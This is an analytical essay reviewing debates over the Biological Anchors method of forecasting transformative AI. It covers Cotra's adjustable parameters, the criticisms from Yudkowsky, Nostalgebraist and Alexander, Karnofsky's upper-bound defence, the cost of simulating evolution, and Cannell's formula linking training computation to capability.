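Some neuroscientists reject the comparison with computers altogether. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from his 2026 book, Romain Brette argues that the brain is not literally a computer because nobody can program it. He defines a program as instructions that a user can change at will to reach some goal. Evolution has no goals, and it does not set synapse strengths directly, because the genome specifies proteins and constrains development but contains no map of the brain. Learning does not count as programming either, because fixed biological processes govern how synapses change, so a cat, for example, cannot program itself to play chess.

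Brette also challenges the idea that synapses are like a network's parameters. Theorists showed long ago that a network of simple artificial neurons can carry out any logical function, but only if a modeller outside the network sets the right connection strengths. He points out that a heap of transistors could also compute anything if someone wired it correctly, yet nobody calls the heap a computer. In a brain, synaptic strengths change along with everything else, so nothing corresponds to the division between a program and the machine that runs it.

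If he is right, forecasters have less reason to treat evolution or childhood as a training run whose operations they can add up. The genome anchor, which treats the bytes of the genome as a model's parameters, looks especially doubtful. Cotra also compares parameters with synapses when estimating how often a model would use each parameter, though she checks her estimate against the speed of human speech and reactions.

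The objection weakens the estimate for running a mind much less, because Carlsmith estimated what a computer would need to match the brain, not what the brain itself computes. Even if nobody can program a brain, a programmable computer may still be able to do the same work. To undermine his estimate, a critic would have to show that computers cannot do what brains do, or that doing it takes far more computation than he allows. Neither follows from the claim that brains are not programmable.

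### The adjustable choices in Bio Anchors

A forecaster must make many choices to turn an estimate of the brain's computation into a target for training. The table shows the main ones in Cotra's report and how much each can change the result.

| Choice | What Cotra chose | Room for disagreement | Effect on the training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's speed compared with the brain's | Ten times faster, or 10^16 FLOP/s | A skilled designer might need less than the brain, and a poor one much more | The tenfold increase adds about 1.8 orders of magnitude |
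| Parameters at that speed | About 3 × 10^14 | 10^13 to 10^17 | About 3 orders of magnitude across the range |
| Horizon length | Three ranges, from seconds to years | One second to several years | About 8 orders of magnitude across the range |
| Weights on the anchors | 30% on the medium horizon, 5% to 20% on the others | The forecaster's judgement | Moves the whole distribution |
| Discount on low values | Less probability near amounts that developers had already tried | How large the discount should be | Raises the lifetime median tenfold |

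The increase over the brain figure raises the training target more than proportionally. Cotra assumes that a faster model also has proportionally more parameters, and more parameters require more training examples. With α at about 0.8, making the model ten times faster therefore multiplies the training target by 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63. By the same arithmetic, the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range for the brain become about seven in the training target.

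She based the increase partly on comparisons between natural and human designs. The ratios in the table reproduced in *Biological Anchors* span five orders of magnitude, and Alexander notes that they change over time. Solar panels, for example, were far worse than their natural counterparts a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now.

To estimate the number of parameters, Cotra reasoned that existing networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and that a transformative model would do this 0.1 to 10 times a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30 because she expected researchers to prefer designs with fewer parameters, which need less data.

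Cotra's discussion of customer service shows how much judgement goes into choosing the horizon. A model that answers customers' calls might learn only from the outcome of each call, which gives a horizon of a few minutes. But much of what it must learn is how to produce sensible English, and for that the horizon might be a single word. Cotra therefore expects the true value to be well below the length of a call. A three-minute call is 360 times as long as a half-second word, so choosing one horizon over the other changes the training target by a factor of 360.

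The discount on low values is easier to defend. Any reasonable forecaster should lower the probability of amounts of computation that developers have already tried, and only the size of the reduction is a matter of judgement.

### From a target to a date

These choices matter less to the date than to the target. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected at 3.6 times a year. If that growth stayed constant, the number of years needed to reach a target T would be:

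years = log₁₀(T / 10^23) / log₁₀(3.6)

The denominator is about 0.556, so each order of magnitude takes about 1.8 years. The last column of the table uses the slower pace that Cotra's assumptions imply after 2025, when effective compute grows tenfold every two and a half years.

| Target (FLOP) | A possible justification | Years at 3.6 times a year | Date | Date at the slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
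| 10^27 | One lifetime, multiplied by a thousand | 7 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 10^31 | Brain-sized network, short horizon | 14 | 2034 | 2040 |
| 10^35 | Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 22 | 2042 | 2050 |
| 10^41 | Evolution | 32 | 2052 | 2065 |

Constant growth is a simplification, since Cotra's trends in spending and prices eventually level off. Growth since 2020 has also been faster than she assumed.

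The example supports part of the charge. Someone who already favored a date between 2027 and 2052 could find a target that produced it or came close, then make small changes to the multipliers to cover the difference. Alexander, who made up a forecast that spaceships would arrive in 2052, writes in *Biological Anchors* that fudging numbers this way is "actually fun and easy".

He was also uneasy that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, close to the dates from expert surveys and forecasting sites. This could mean that different methods were finding the same truth, or that everyone was adjusting their numbers towards the same answer. The anchors might also agree with one another because, at the slower pace, targets from 10^31 to 10^38 produce dates less than eighteen years apart, even if nobody has adjusted the numbers.

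Alexander tested the model by changing several settings in Cotra's spreadsheet. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and less to the genome, cut maximum spending from 1% to 0.1% of the economy, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in computing prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This shows that a sceptical reader can change the settings without moving the forecast much, but it is a weak test of how far the date can move, because some of his changes made the date earlier and others made it later.

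The pace of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model is adjustable. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because she thought progress on a transformative model would probably be slower, and acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in the change. Over thirty years, halving every 16 months reduces the requirement by almost seven orders of magnitude, while halving every two and a half years reduces it by less than four. When the Open Philanthropy character in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* mentions this parameter, Yudkowsky answers that he had been wondering "what sort of tunable underdetermined parameters" had let the model arrive at thirty years so exactly. He offers no evidence that Cotra chose the value to get that date, and the reasons she gave for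 it were unrelated to the date.

### Nostalgebraist's complaint about hardware

Nostalgebraist thought the anchors mattered less than they appeared to. He read Cotra's model as an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If it does, somebody will eventually be able to afford enough computation for AI, even by a method as absurd as simulating the whole evolution of animal life. The choice of anchor affects how long this takes, but most of the conclusion follows from the assumption about hardware.

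Alexander replies in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that every forecast has background assumptions. Cotra's forecast also assumes, for example, that no meteor hits the Earth first. If hardware keeps improving, her model is still useful for calculating when a particular amount of computation becomes affordable.

The comparison with a meteor is too generous, since a forecaster can safely ignore meteors but has good reason to doubt that chips will keep improving for decades. In Nostalgebraist's own figures, the model gave a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100 with Cotra's hardware forecast, and 34% with no further improvement in hardware. That is a large drop, but the model is not simply a restatement of Moore's law. The remaining 34% comes from rising budgets and better algorithms, which are enough to reach the lower anchors without better hardware.

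Nostalgebraist added that the forecast of algorithmic progress also deserved little trust. Cotra had written that she had done very little research on it and spent less time on it than on any other main component of the model. Alexander came to think that Nostalgebraist's aside was the better criticism, because the largest error turned out to be in that forecast. He credits Nostalgebraist with seeing that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

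### The case for visible assumptions

Having many adjustable numbers is also a merit if readers can see them. Along with her report, Cotra published the code for her distributions, a spreadsheet for the dates, and conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast beside her best guess. A critic who dislikes an assumption can change it and see how the forecast changes. A forecaster who relies on intuition makes just as many assumptions, but nobody else can inspect them. Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, treats the model as a tool for informing a view of timelines, not as a complete source of one.

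Stated assumptions also let readers find out what went wrong in a forecast. Alexander could trace most of the error in Cotra's date to one parameter because she had written it down and explained where it came from. It would be hard to do the same for Yudkowsky's expectation of earlier AGI, since he chose not to state his intuitions as a probability distribution.

Even if readers can adjust a number, the forecast may still allow for too little uncertainty about it. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argues that adding moderate uncertainty to several parameters would make the final distribution much wider, so the model may do little to narrow anyone's beliefs. It accepts that Cotra's claims were modest and that she had tested changes to her assumptions. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, likewise found the model overconfident because it gave some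 trends a single fixed value instead of a range. The published probabilities therefore did not reflect the chance that those values were wrong.

### Honest revision and fitting

Yudkowsky illustrates after-the-fact fitting with a theory that a coin always comes up heads on certain occasions. If the theory is vague about which occasions count, its defender can decide whether each flip counts after seeing how the coin landed. A biological forecast has the same weakness if the forecaster decides which anchor was right only after learning whether AI has arrived.

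An honest revision has a reason that would hold even if the old forecast had not failed. Adding the computation used in training passes this test, because it can be measured directly in real systems. Cotra's multiplier of a thousand on the lifetime anchor is less well justified. She gave reasons for a large adjustment, but not for choosing a thousand over a hundred or ten thousand.

It also matters whether the forecaster says in advance how a failure will change the forecast. Cotra's weights make this possible. Suppose developers train models well past the lifetime and short-horizon targets, after allowing for better algorithms, and none is transformative. Those two anchors held 25% of her probability. Removing them and scaling up the rest in proportion would raise the medium-horizon anchor from 30% to 40%, and evolution from 10% to about 13%. The real calculation would be more complicated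 because each anchor covers a range of values, but the rule leaves the forecaster little choice. Adding a new anchor at 10^50 after the others had failed would be fitting the target to the results, unless independent evidence supported it.

Even with such a rule, the model would be hard to refute, because Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that no anchor is high enough. The model therefore allows for failure at every target. But anyone could calculate beforehand how much each failure would shift the probabilities.

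A forecaster can also apply the method to earlier years, using only what people knew then. The Open Philanthropy character in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* says the report tries to do this and still gets an answer around 2050. A date that stayed the same whichever year the forecast was made from would be evidence against the suspicion that forecasters always place AI thirty years away. Yudkowsky answers that hindsight can enter through the choice of method. Someone in 2020 chose which trends and anchors to apply to the past, and a forecaster working in 1990 might have chosen others.

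## The defence that anchors set bounds and not dates

Forecasting a specific date requires picking the right anchor, but judging which dates are reasonable does not, because an anchor that is probably too high can still show roughly how much computation would be enough. Karnofsky defended Bio Anchors on these grounds in 2021 and used the same argument against Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.

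### What Karnofsky concedes

Like Cotra, Karnofsky doubts that transformative AI will come from one enormous training run of brute-force trial and error. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first, attracting money and attention and producing data on how people use them. The systems would then spread through the economy and become less narrow, through new designs as well as larger training runs. Eventually some combination of them could automate enough of science to be transformative.

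He also doubts that computation is the only obstacle. A developer has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the task that matters, which may be prohibitively difficult. Some tasks may be impossible to learn by trial and error. But a breakthrough, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could make most of the trial and error unnecessary. Cotra's model includes none of these possibilities.

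Karnofsky contrasts Bio Anchors with climate models, which, as he understands them, estimate every major factor and combine the estimates into a best guess of future temperature. Bio Anchors leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so he does not think it can identify the most likely year. He uses it, along with informal reasoning about what it omits, to judge which probabilities a reasonable person could defend.

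### His probabilities for 2036, 2060 and 2100

The table shows the probabilities Karnofsky gave in 2021 and the computation he expected to be affordable by each date.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with | Computation affordable by then, on Cotra's trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Enough for the lower anchors, but probably not for long-horizon training |
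| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Enough to train a model ten times the brain's size on long-horizon tasks |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | Enough to match all the animals in history |

Karnofsky thought the training runs affordable by 2060 would be about as large as anyone could imagine needing. Researchers would also have had 40 years to improve their methods and collect data, about as long as the time between the Apple IIe and his article. He would therefore be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He usually takes mild surprise to mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a claim carried a burden of proof.

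By 2100, developers would also be able to afford as much computation as evolution used, and they would have worked on the problem for longer than programmable computers had existed by 2021. The case for 2036 depended on several uncertain things going right. If long-horizon training were necessary, probably nobody would be able to afford it by then, and 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data. But he thought Bio Anchors slightly understated the chance of an early arrival, because profitable AI products could attract investment that led to better products.

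The anchors bound timelines mainly from one side, by limiting how late AI is likely to be. Plentiful computation gives Karnofsky a reason not to put the probability for 2060 below 25%, but it doesn't justify keeping it below 75%, since somebody might at any time find a method that needs less computation. His upper limits come from caution about confident long-range predictions. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he says that his case against earlier dates is mostly the lack of strong arguments for them, plus the burden of proof.

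### Why the estimate should err late

Cotra estimated the cost of one route to transformative AI, which she called the big model path. She argued that by the time developers can afford this route, somebody may plausibly have used it or a cheaper one. Let A(t) be the effective compute that a developer can afford in year t, and let C be the amount that each route needs. If computation is the only obstacle, transformative AI becomes possible in the first year when

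A(t) ≥ min(C_big, C_1, C_2, …)

C_1, C_2 and so on are the amounts of computation all the other routes need, including routes nobody has thought of yet. Adding a route can lower the minimum but not raise it. So if the big model path works, other routes can only bring the date forward, and an estimate based on that path alone should tend to be too late.

This defence answers a large part of Yudkowsky's essay, in which the Open Philanthropy character assumes that deep learning will almost certainly produce AGI. Karnofsky quotes passages from Cotra's report that explicitly allow for a different kind of AI method. Cotra also treated each anchor as representing many unknown routes of about the same difficulty, not just the one she described.

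However, Cotra did not conclude that her probabilities were too low. She writes that her "model is not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI", and it estimates only whether some project could afford the training run. For a year as early as 2025, she expected the estimate to overstate the chance of transformative AI, because missing datasets, safety testing or regulation could delay a project that had enough computation. For a year as late as 2075, she expected it to understate the chance, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

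Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers still considered her probabilities low-end estimates. Cotra treated them as a rough central estimate, and admitted that she had combined many considerations in her head to reach that judgement. Karnofsky's reading therefore has support in the report, but a reader who treats 2050 as a date by which AI will probably have arrived claims more than Cotra did.

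### Whether the costly route would work at all

The argument that developers may find a route needing less computation assumes, like any soft upper bound, that the route needing more would work. Yudkowsky, who suspected that GPT-style models would level off, thinks this assumption is probably false. He adds that the quantities in Cotra's formula might not apply to the first AGI, for example if an important part of it is not a neural network. This second objection does little to weaken a bound. If someone builds a different kind of system first because it needs less computation, Cotra's estimate will have been too late, which is the direction in which she said it should err.

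The objection that the route would not work is more serious. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky does not defend the exact GPT design, but he thinks something not too different would be a strong contender, especially with decades to develop new methods and training environments. He calls a slightly modified version of the premise "tentative and probably true", where Yudkowsky had called the original tentative and probably false. He also notes that most of Yudkowsky's essay is about other things.

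The strength of the bound depends on how likely the route is to work. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the necessary computation is affordable by 2060 and, if it is, a 70% chance that everything else is ready. If the route is 90% likely to work, the probability of transformative AI by 2060 is at least 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%. If the route is only 30% likely to work, the minimum falls to about 17%, which rules out very little. These inputs are illustrative, but they show why two people who agree about the price of computation can disagree about the bound.

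Cotra stated the premise openly. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* quotes her as committed to the view that researchers using 2020 methods could probably train a transformative model within a few years of trying, if they had as much data as they wanted and an amount of computation between that of one human lifetime and that of evolution. She added that her model would not be useful to anyone who thought this improbable.

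The allowance for unlimited data matters if suitable data is hard to get. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply argued that data and training environments could be a much bigger obstacle than computation. The commenter thought GPT-3's developers were lucky because a model can learn to predict the next word from the vast amount of text people had already written. Another commenter answered that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend another $1 billion on 2,000 professionals, each paid $100,000 a year for five years, to build environments and collect data. The first commenter replied that this works for translations and labelled videos, but that data for transformative tasks may be much harder to create.

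Neither commenter could show how hard it would be to assemble the data. But their exchange does show that a bound on computation doesn't by itself set a bound on dates. If assembling the data takes twenty years longer than raising the money for the computers, human-level AI will arrive twenty years later than forecast, even though Cotra's figure for computation was high enough.

### Evolution and research as separate paths

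In a comment, the AI alignment researcher Adam Shimi compared evolution and human research to two paths through a space of possible designs. He thought *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* assumed that research follows either evolution's path or a faster one to the same place, an assumption Yudkowsky disputes.

Shimi allowed one exception. If somebody could work out the computation needed to simulate evolution in all the detail that matters, the figure would be an upper bound, because anyone with that much computation could run the simulation. But he thought the number was so large, and the necessary level of detail so uncertain, that it was irrelevant to timelines.

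Karnofsky replied that evolution was only a minor part of Bio Anchors, used mainly as an upper bound, and that even the evolution anchor implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. He did not think a difference between two processes was enough to refute the guess that the second needs no more computation than the first. He accepted that the comparisons are loose and that the argument relies on some shared intuitions, but he found those intuitions reasonable.

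Shimi's objection is strong against using evolution to estimate how much computation research will need, but much weaker against using it as an upper limit. A walker looking for a shortcut through a forest might know that the road around it is 50 kilometres long. The walker can't work out the shortcut's length from that, but can still take the road if the search fails, so the journey need not be much longer than 50 kilometres plus the distance wasted on the search. This limit holds only if the road is open, which for AI means that researchers can rerun evolution and that the rerun is likely to produce intelligence again.

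### The cost of simulating a world

Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP covers only the operations of nervous systems. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objected that neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a simulation would need to compute the animal's surroundings too. Even AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had to track the board as well as run its network.

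Sempere had found the evolution anchor especially persuasive because he believed that rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans. He could not say how much computation the anchor missed by leaving out the simulation of the environment. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while one supercomputer built to predict the weather runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and simulates only the atmosphere. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the problem with him, said that an extra 10% would not matter, a factor of ten would be a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster.

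Cotra assumed that running the model would take much more computation than running its environment. For a model that learns from text, images or code, the environment takes almost none. Programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games, and she saw no reason for the environment's share to grow as models became larger. If a model needed other intelligent agents in its environment, they could be copies of itself. She thought her assumption was likely to hold but was not confident.

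One commenter answered Sempere by working out how much computation could go to simulating the environment. Cotra's evolution anchor allows 10^25 FLOP for each simulated second of animal brains, so another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would raise the total by only 40%. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres, this is about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, or 10^12 FLOP/s for each square of 10 metres by 10 metres. That is about the power of a good graphics card, which the commenter thought was probably enough for a detailed physical simulation. The programmers could also use a smaller planet and concentrate the computation where the animals are.

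The result depends on which animals need a detailed simulated environment. Cotra's calculation includes about 10^21 animals, most of them tiny worms, and the same budget allows only about 10^4 FLOP/s for each animal's environment. Giving every worm's environment the computing power of a modest graphics card would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP. The commenter doubted that the worms mattered so much and thought other shortcuts might save about six orders of magnitude.

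Sempere was not fully convinced, because objects and animals move between squares and the computers would constantly have to exchange information to keep the world consistent. Another participant pointed out that better learning algorithms would not necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate environments, so the computation needed to rerun evolution might fall more slowly than Cotra's trends imply. The simulation would also have to run more than 30 million times faster than real life to cover Cotra's 10^16 seconds of evolutionary history in ten years. The commenter who had proposed the budget accepted that communication delays could stretch the run to decades.

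Ahuja and Schmidt collected attempts to put a number on the whole problem. Running the hardware for Minecraft or for an atmospheric simulation for a billion years would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, a negligible addition to 10^41. But this is too favourable, because a single copy of Minecraft could not hold anything like 10^21 animals. At the other extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose suggested simulating life atom by atom:

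10^10 people × 10^28 atoms each × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60

The units are FLOP if one atom requires one FLOP per second, a rate Ahuja and Schmidt consider far too low. They also found no explanation for the factor of a million.

Ege Erdil, another critic of the evolution anchor, avoided the question of detail by starting from the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun. He calculated how many bits that energy could erase at the theoretical minimum energy per bit, then greatly reduced the number because real systems are less efficient and most of the energy does not go into evolution. He arrived at about 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced his assumptions about efficiency with the rates at which human brains and bodies turn energy into computation, and obtained 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly less than Cotra's figure.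 This supports her count of what nervous systems did, but it does not settle Sempere's objection because, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

They also spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world in which intelligence might evolve, but gave up when they realised that a figure for such a world would reflect their guesses about what evolution could have managed with, not what it actually used. This is a problem for the bound. A complete simulation of the Earth is based on history but needs far too much computation, and every simplification that makes it feasible depends on a judgement about which parts of history mattered.

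Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had already favoured simpler worlds, thinking it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely imitate nature. Programmers could design a world that rewarded abstract reasoning, whereas much of natural selection concerned other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. They could not estimate the reduction in computation, which they said might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

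The savings in computation would need to be large. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that rerunning a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s for the neurons alone, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron was, or roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. They concluded that even another century of Moore's law would not make a straightforward simulation possible. Cotra's figure is near the low end of their range, and her confidence that developers might afford it this century depends on simple neuron models as well as an environment that takes little computation to simulate.

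### The chance that evolution was lucky

Even if simulating the environment took no computation, a rerun of evolution might fail. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people would find intelligent life on their own planet however unlikely it was to evolve there, because otherwise nobody would be there to notice. If only one in 10^1000 planets with life produced human-level intelligence, researchers who matched the computation of one successful planet would have almost no chance of repeating its success.

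What people can infer from their own existence depends on a dispute in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom compare two principles:

- The *self-sampling assumption* tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all humans.
- The *self-indication assumption* adds that, other things being equal, the fact that they exist should make them favour theories on which there are many observers.

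Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Under the first principle, someone who learns that they are in one of the first ten rooms should be 100/101 confident of heads, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% would be after tails. Adding the second principle makes heads and tails equally likely, because the hundredfold larger population after tails cancels this effect.

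The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains far more observers. This would largely remove the worry that human evolution was lucky. But Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to drawing such a confident conclusion from so little observation. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the existence of humans is no evidence either way, so the argument needs facts that would not appear in every history that produced intelligent life.

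Repeated evolution is one such fact. Human existence guarantees that each necessary step happened once, but not that it happened several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from humans, and crows and elephants also developed impressive intelligence independently. This makes it less likely that the steps from simple nervous systems to complex animal brains required extraordinary luck. However, these animals may use kinds of thinking that could never develop into human-level intelligence, and they all inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor.

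Timing provides more evidence. A burglar who has one hour to open several locks by trial and error, some of which would normally take days, will rarely succeed. When he does, on average each hard lock will have taken about the same time, and a similar amount of time will be left at the end. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to evolution, where the hard locks are steps that would normally take longer than a planet's habitable life. The Earth may have about a billion habitable years left, which suggests only a few hard steps. In Hanson's model with seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as the Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

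Programmers do not have to reinvent cells, so an improbable origin of life would not increase the computation they need for AI. They would need to allow for luck in the evolution of nervous systems. The evidence from repeated evolution and timing that luck played a small role is strongest for the period after nervous systems first appeared. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate that selection effects could raise the evolution anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10^47 FLOP. He thought no increase would be necessary if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed in the last ten million years.

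*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes an alternative in which none of the transitions leading to humans was intrinsically improbable in the time available. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the lead author, Dan Mills, as saying that hard steps "may not actually exist". If this is right, evolution becomes a safer bound, but the uncertainty about simulating its environment remains.

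### Who has reason to change their mind

*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* is explicitly aimed at people who feel that transformative AI is nowhere close and that they can ignore it. The significant point for them is that, within a century, developers might go from being unable to run a brain-sized model to having more computation than even cautious estimates require. Someone who gives transformative AI a 5% chance by 2100 then has to explain what would still prevent it, although this doesn't prove that it will arrive. Karnofsky also wanted the bound to help him decide how seriously to take the possibility that this is the most important century in history.

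Karnofsky did not expect Bio Anchors to change the minds of people who already expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, because he thought it gave them no positive argument to do so. People also drew different dates from the same analysis, and Karnofsky knew some whose median timelines were 15 years or less. Shimi said that the report had not changed his beliefs at all, because GPT-3 already had. He complained that it used many assumptions to reach a conclusion weaker than the assumptions themselves.

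Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey in which the report was the second most common source that respondents relied on for their AI timelines, although they suspect that most people used its rough conclusions rather than its exact output. They thought the report had become less informative by 2023, because forecasters could by then extrapolate from the growing abilities of real systems.

Objections to the evolution anchor also matter more to readers who rely heavily on it. Cotra gave it a weight of only 10%, so raising it by six orders of magnitude would barely affect her median. The forecast of a sceptic who accepts only this anchor would change much more. At the pace Cotra assumed, six orders of magnitude take 15 years, and longer once spending and chip prices level off, which could move the sceptic's date past 2100. Sempere recommended that most readers change their timelines by between 0.1%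 and 10%, and that those who relied heavily on evolution change them by more. Some defenders go further and spread their probability over the amounts of computation below the bound, which requires a separate argument.

Even people who doubt the bound may have reason to act on it. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply argued that it makes sense to put the burden of proof on early dates when forecasting AI's arrival, but not when deciding what to do about it, because preparing too late could be worse than preparing too early. Karnofsky agreed and said he often acted as though AI were 10 to 15 years away, partly because he thought his work would matter most in that case.

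### What would show the bound to be false

An upper bound is still correct if transformative AI arrives with much less computation than the anchors suggest. The bound is wrong if developers reach an anchor's figure, after adjusting for better algorithms, and still cannot build transformative AI. Under Cotra's commitment, they must also have suitable data and have had a few years to try. A defender should say beforehand which data and tasks would count as suitable.

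A direct test of the evolution anchor is decades away if Cotra's trends hold, so evidence against it would have to be indirect. Biologists might find that some step after the first nervous systems was extremely improbable. Experiments with artificial evolution might show that agents become more intelligent only in much more detailed worlds, so that simulating the environment takes far more computation than running the brains. Either result would mean that the anchor's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is too low.

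Karnofsky's probabilities are harder to refute. If AI has not arrived by 2060 but computation is much more expensive than Cotra expected, nobody will have tested the bound. If developers have all the computation she predicted and AI still has not arrived, that will be modest evidence against him. He gave this outcome a 50% chance, and someone at the bottom of his reasonable range would give it 75%, so it would favour the more sceptical view by three to two.

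## The stronger defence that computation predicts capability in brains and machines alike

Karnofsky's bound requires only an amount of computation that would probably be enough. Other defenders of biological comparisons make the stronger claim that the computation used to train a brain or a machine largely determines how capable it becomes. If so, forecasters can compare AI systems with bees and ravens as well as with people, and can check the comparison before anyone builds AGI. Jacob Cannell, who also argues that brains are close to the limits of efficiency, expressed this view as a formula in 2022.

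### One formula for animals and networks

Cannell's formula is:

P = C × T

Cannell proposes that the capability of the best systems is proportional to P, the total number of operations a network performs in training. P is C, the number of operations per cycle, multiplied by T, the number of training cycles. An animal's training time is the time it takes to grow up. Cannell leaves out evolution's computation because he thinks a genome can store only about as much information as a tiny brain, so a large brain has to learn most of what it knows.

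The formula applies only to flexible, efficient networks whose memory is roughly in proportion to their data. Other systems can do a great deal of computation without becoming capable. Cannell's table includes the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum from 2018 to 2022, which learned nothing despite doing the equivalent of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, thousands of times his figure for a human.

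A raven has about 2 × 10^12 synapses and takes about 10^8 seconds, or three years, to mature. Cannell counts each synapse as performing 100 operations a second, so C is 2 × 10^12, T is 10^10, and P is 2 × 10^22.

Cannell's closest artificial match is VPT, an OpenAI system that learned to play the video game Minecraft from 70,000 hours of recordings of people playing. It processed about 1.5 × 10^11 frames (20 frames a second, with 30 passes through the recordings) at about 3 × 10^11 operations each, so P is about 5 × 10^22. The formula therefore predicts that VPT is slightly more capable than a raven. Cannell judged it to be between a cat and a raven, because it could use several tools to make diamond equipment but had a simpler design and much less memory than a raven's brain.

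These are some of his other figures:

| System | Training computation (operations) | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 | Simple worm behaviour |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | General animal behaviour |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 | Classify images |
| Lizard | 10^19 | General animal behaviour |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 | Play Go at professional level |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | Hunt, play, explore |
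| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
| Human language areas | 10^24 | Human language |
| Whole human brain, to age 30 | 10^25 | General intelligence |

Cannell combined these totals with the historical growth of training computation. According to his model, AI should have matched roundworms in the mid-1990s, honey bees between 2012 and 2016, and ravens between 2016 and 2024, and it should match humans between 2026 and 2032. Narrower abilities should come earlier, with human-level vision and language around 2024, give or take three years, and this prediction has held up well for language.

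He gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032, after allowing for the possibility that chips stop improving, that human brains have some special design, or that companies prefer narrow AI. The computation looked affordable, since he calculated that fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's next graphics chips could perform 10^25 operations in a year for a few tens of millions of dollars. He expected AGI to need some new algorithms too, but thought ideas were easier to get than the hardware to test them.

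The forecast depends on the human brain having no fundamentally new design. Cannell argues that it is an ordinary primate brain, enlarged and trained for longer. Its main parts also exist in other mammals, and he thinks evolution had too little time after the human line split off to invent a major new design. He attributes the gap in ability between people and ravens, whose totals differ by a factor of only 500, mostly to culture. Once early humans could pass on inventions reliably, each person could learn from a compressed record of earlier discoveries.

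### How much the fit proves

Cannell ranked the animals by imagining how a committee of experts would order them. That works well enough for comparing a roundworm with a cat, but it is harder to compare a lizard with AlphaGo, which only plays Go. He acknowledges that most of his AI systems are too specialised to compare directly, and says that generality and performance each require computation. This is reasonable, but it makes the formula hard to refute, because a defender can call a system narrow if it seems too good for its total computation, or general if it seems too weak.

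A ranking also can't show that capability is proportional to computation, because the order would be the same if capability grew with the square root or the logarithm of P. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asked in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* whether anyone had a "real life elo" that covers both humans and algorithms. Elo is the chess rating system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. No such scale exists for ravens, people and language models.

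How animals compare with machines depends on the assumed 100 operations a second. Cannell gives the average firing rate of neurons as about one a second, but multiplies it by 100 because he reckons that each of the brain's sparse signals does the work of 100 operations in present-day networks. This adjustment may be correct, but without it a human's total would be 10^23 operations, less than GPT-3's, although GPT-3 was far from human-level in general ability.

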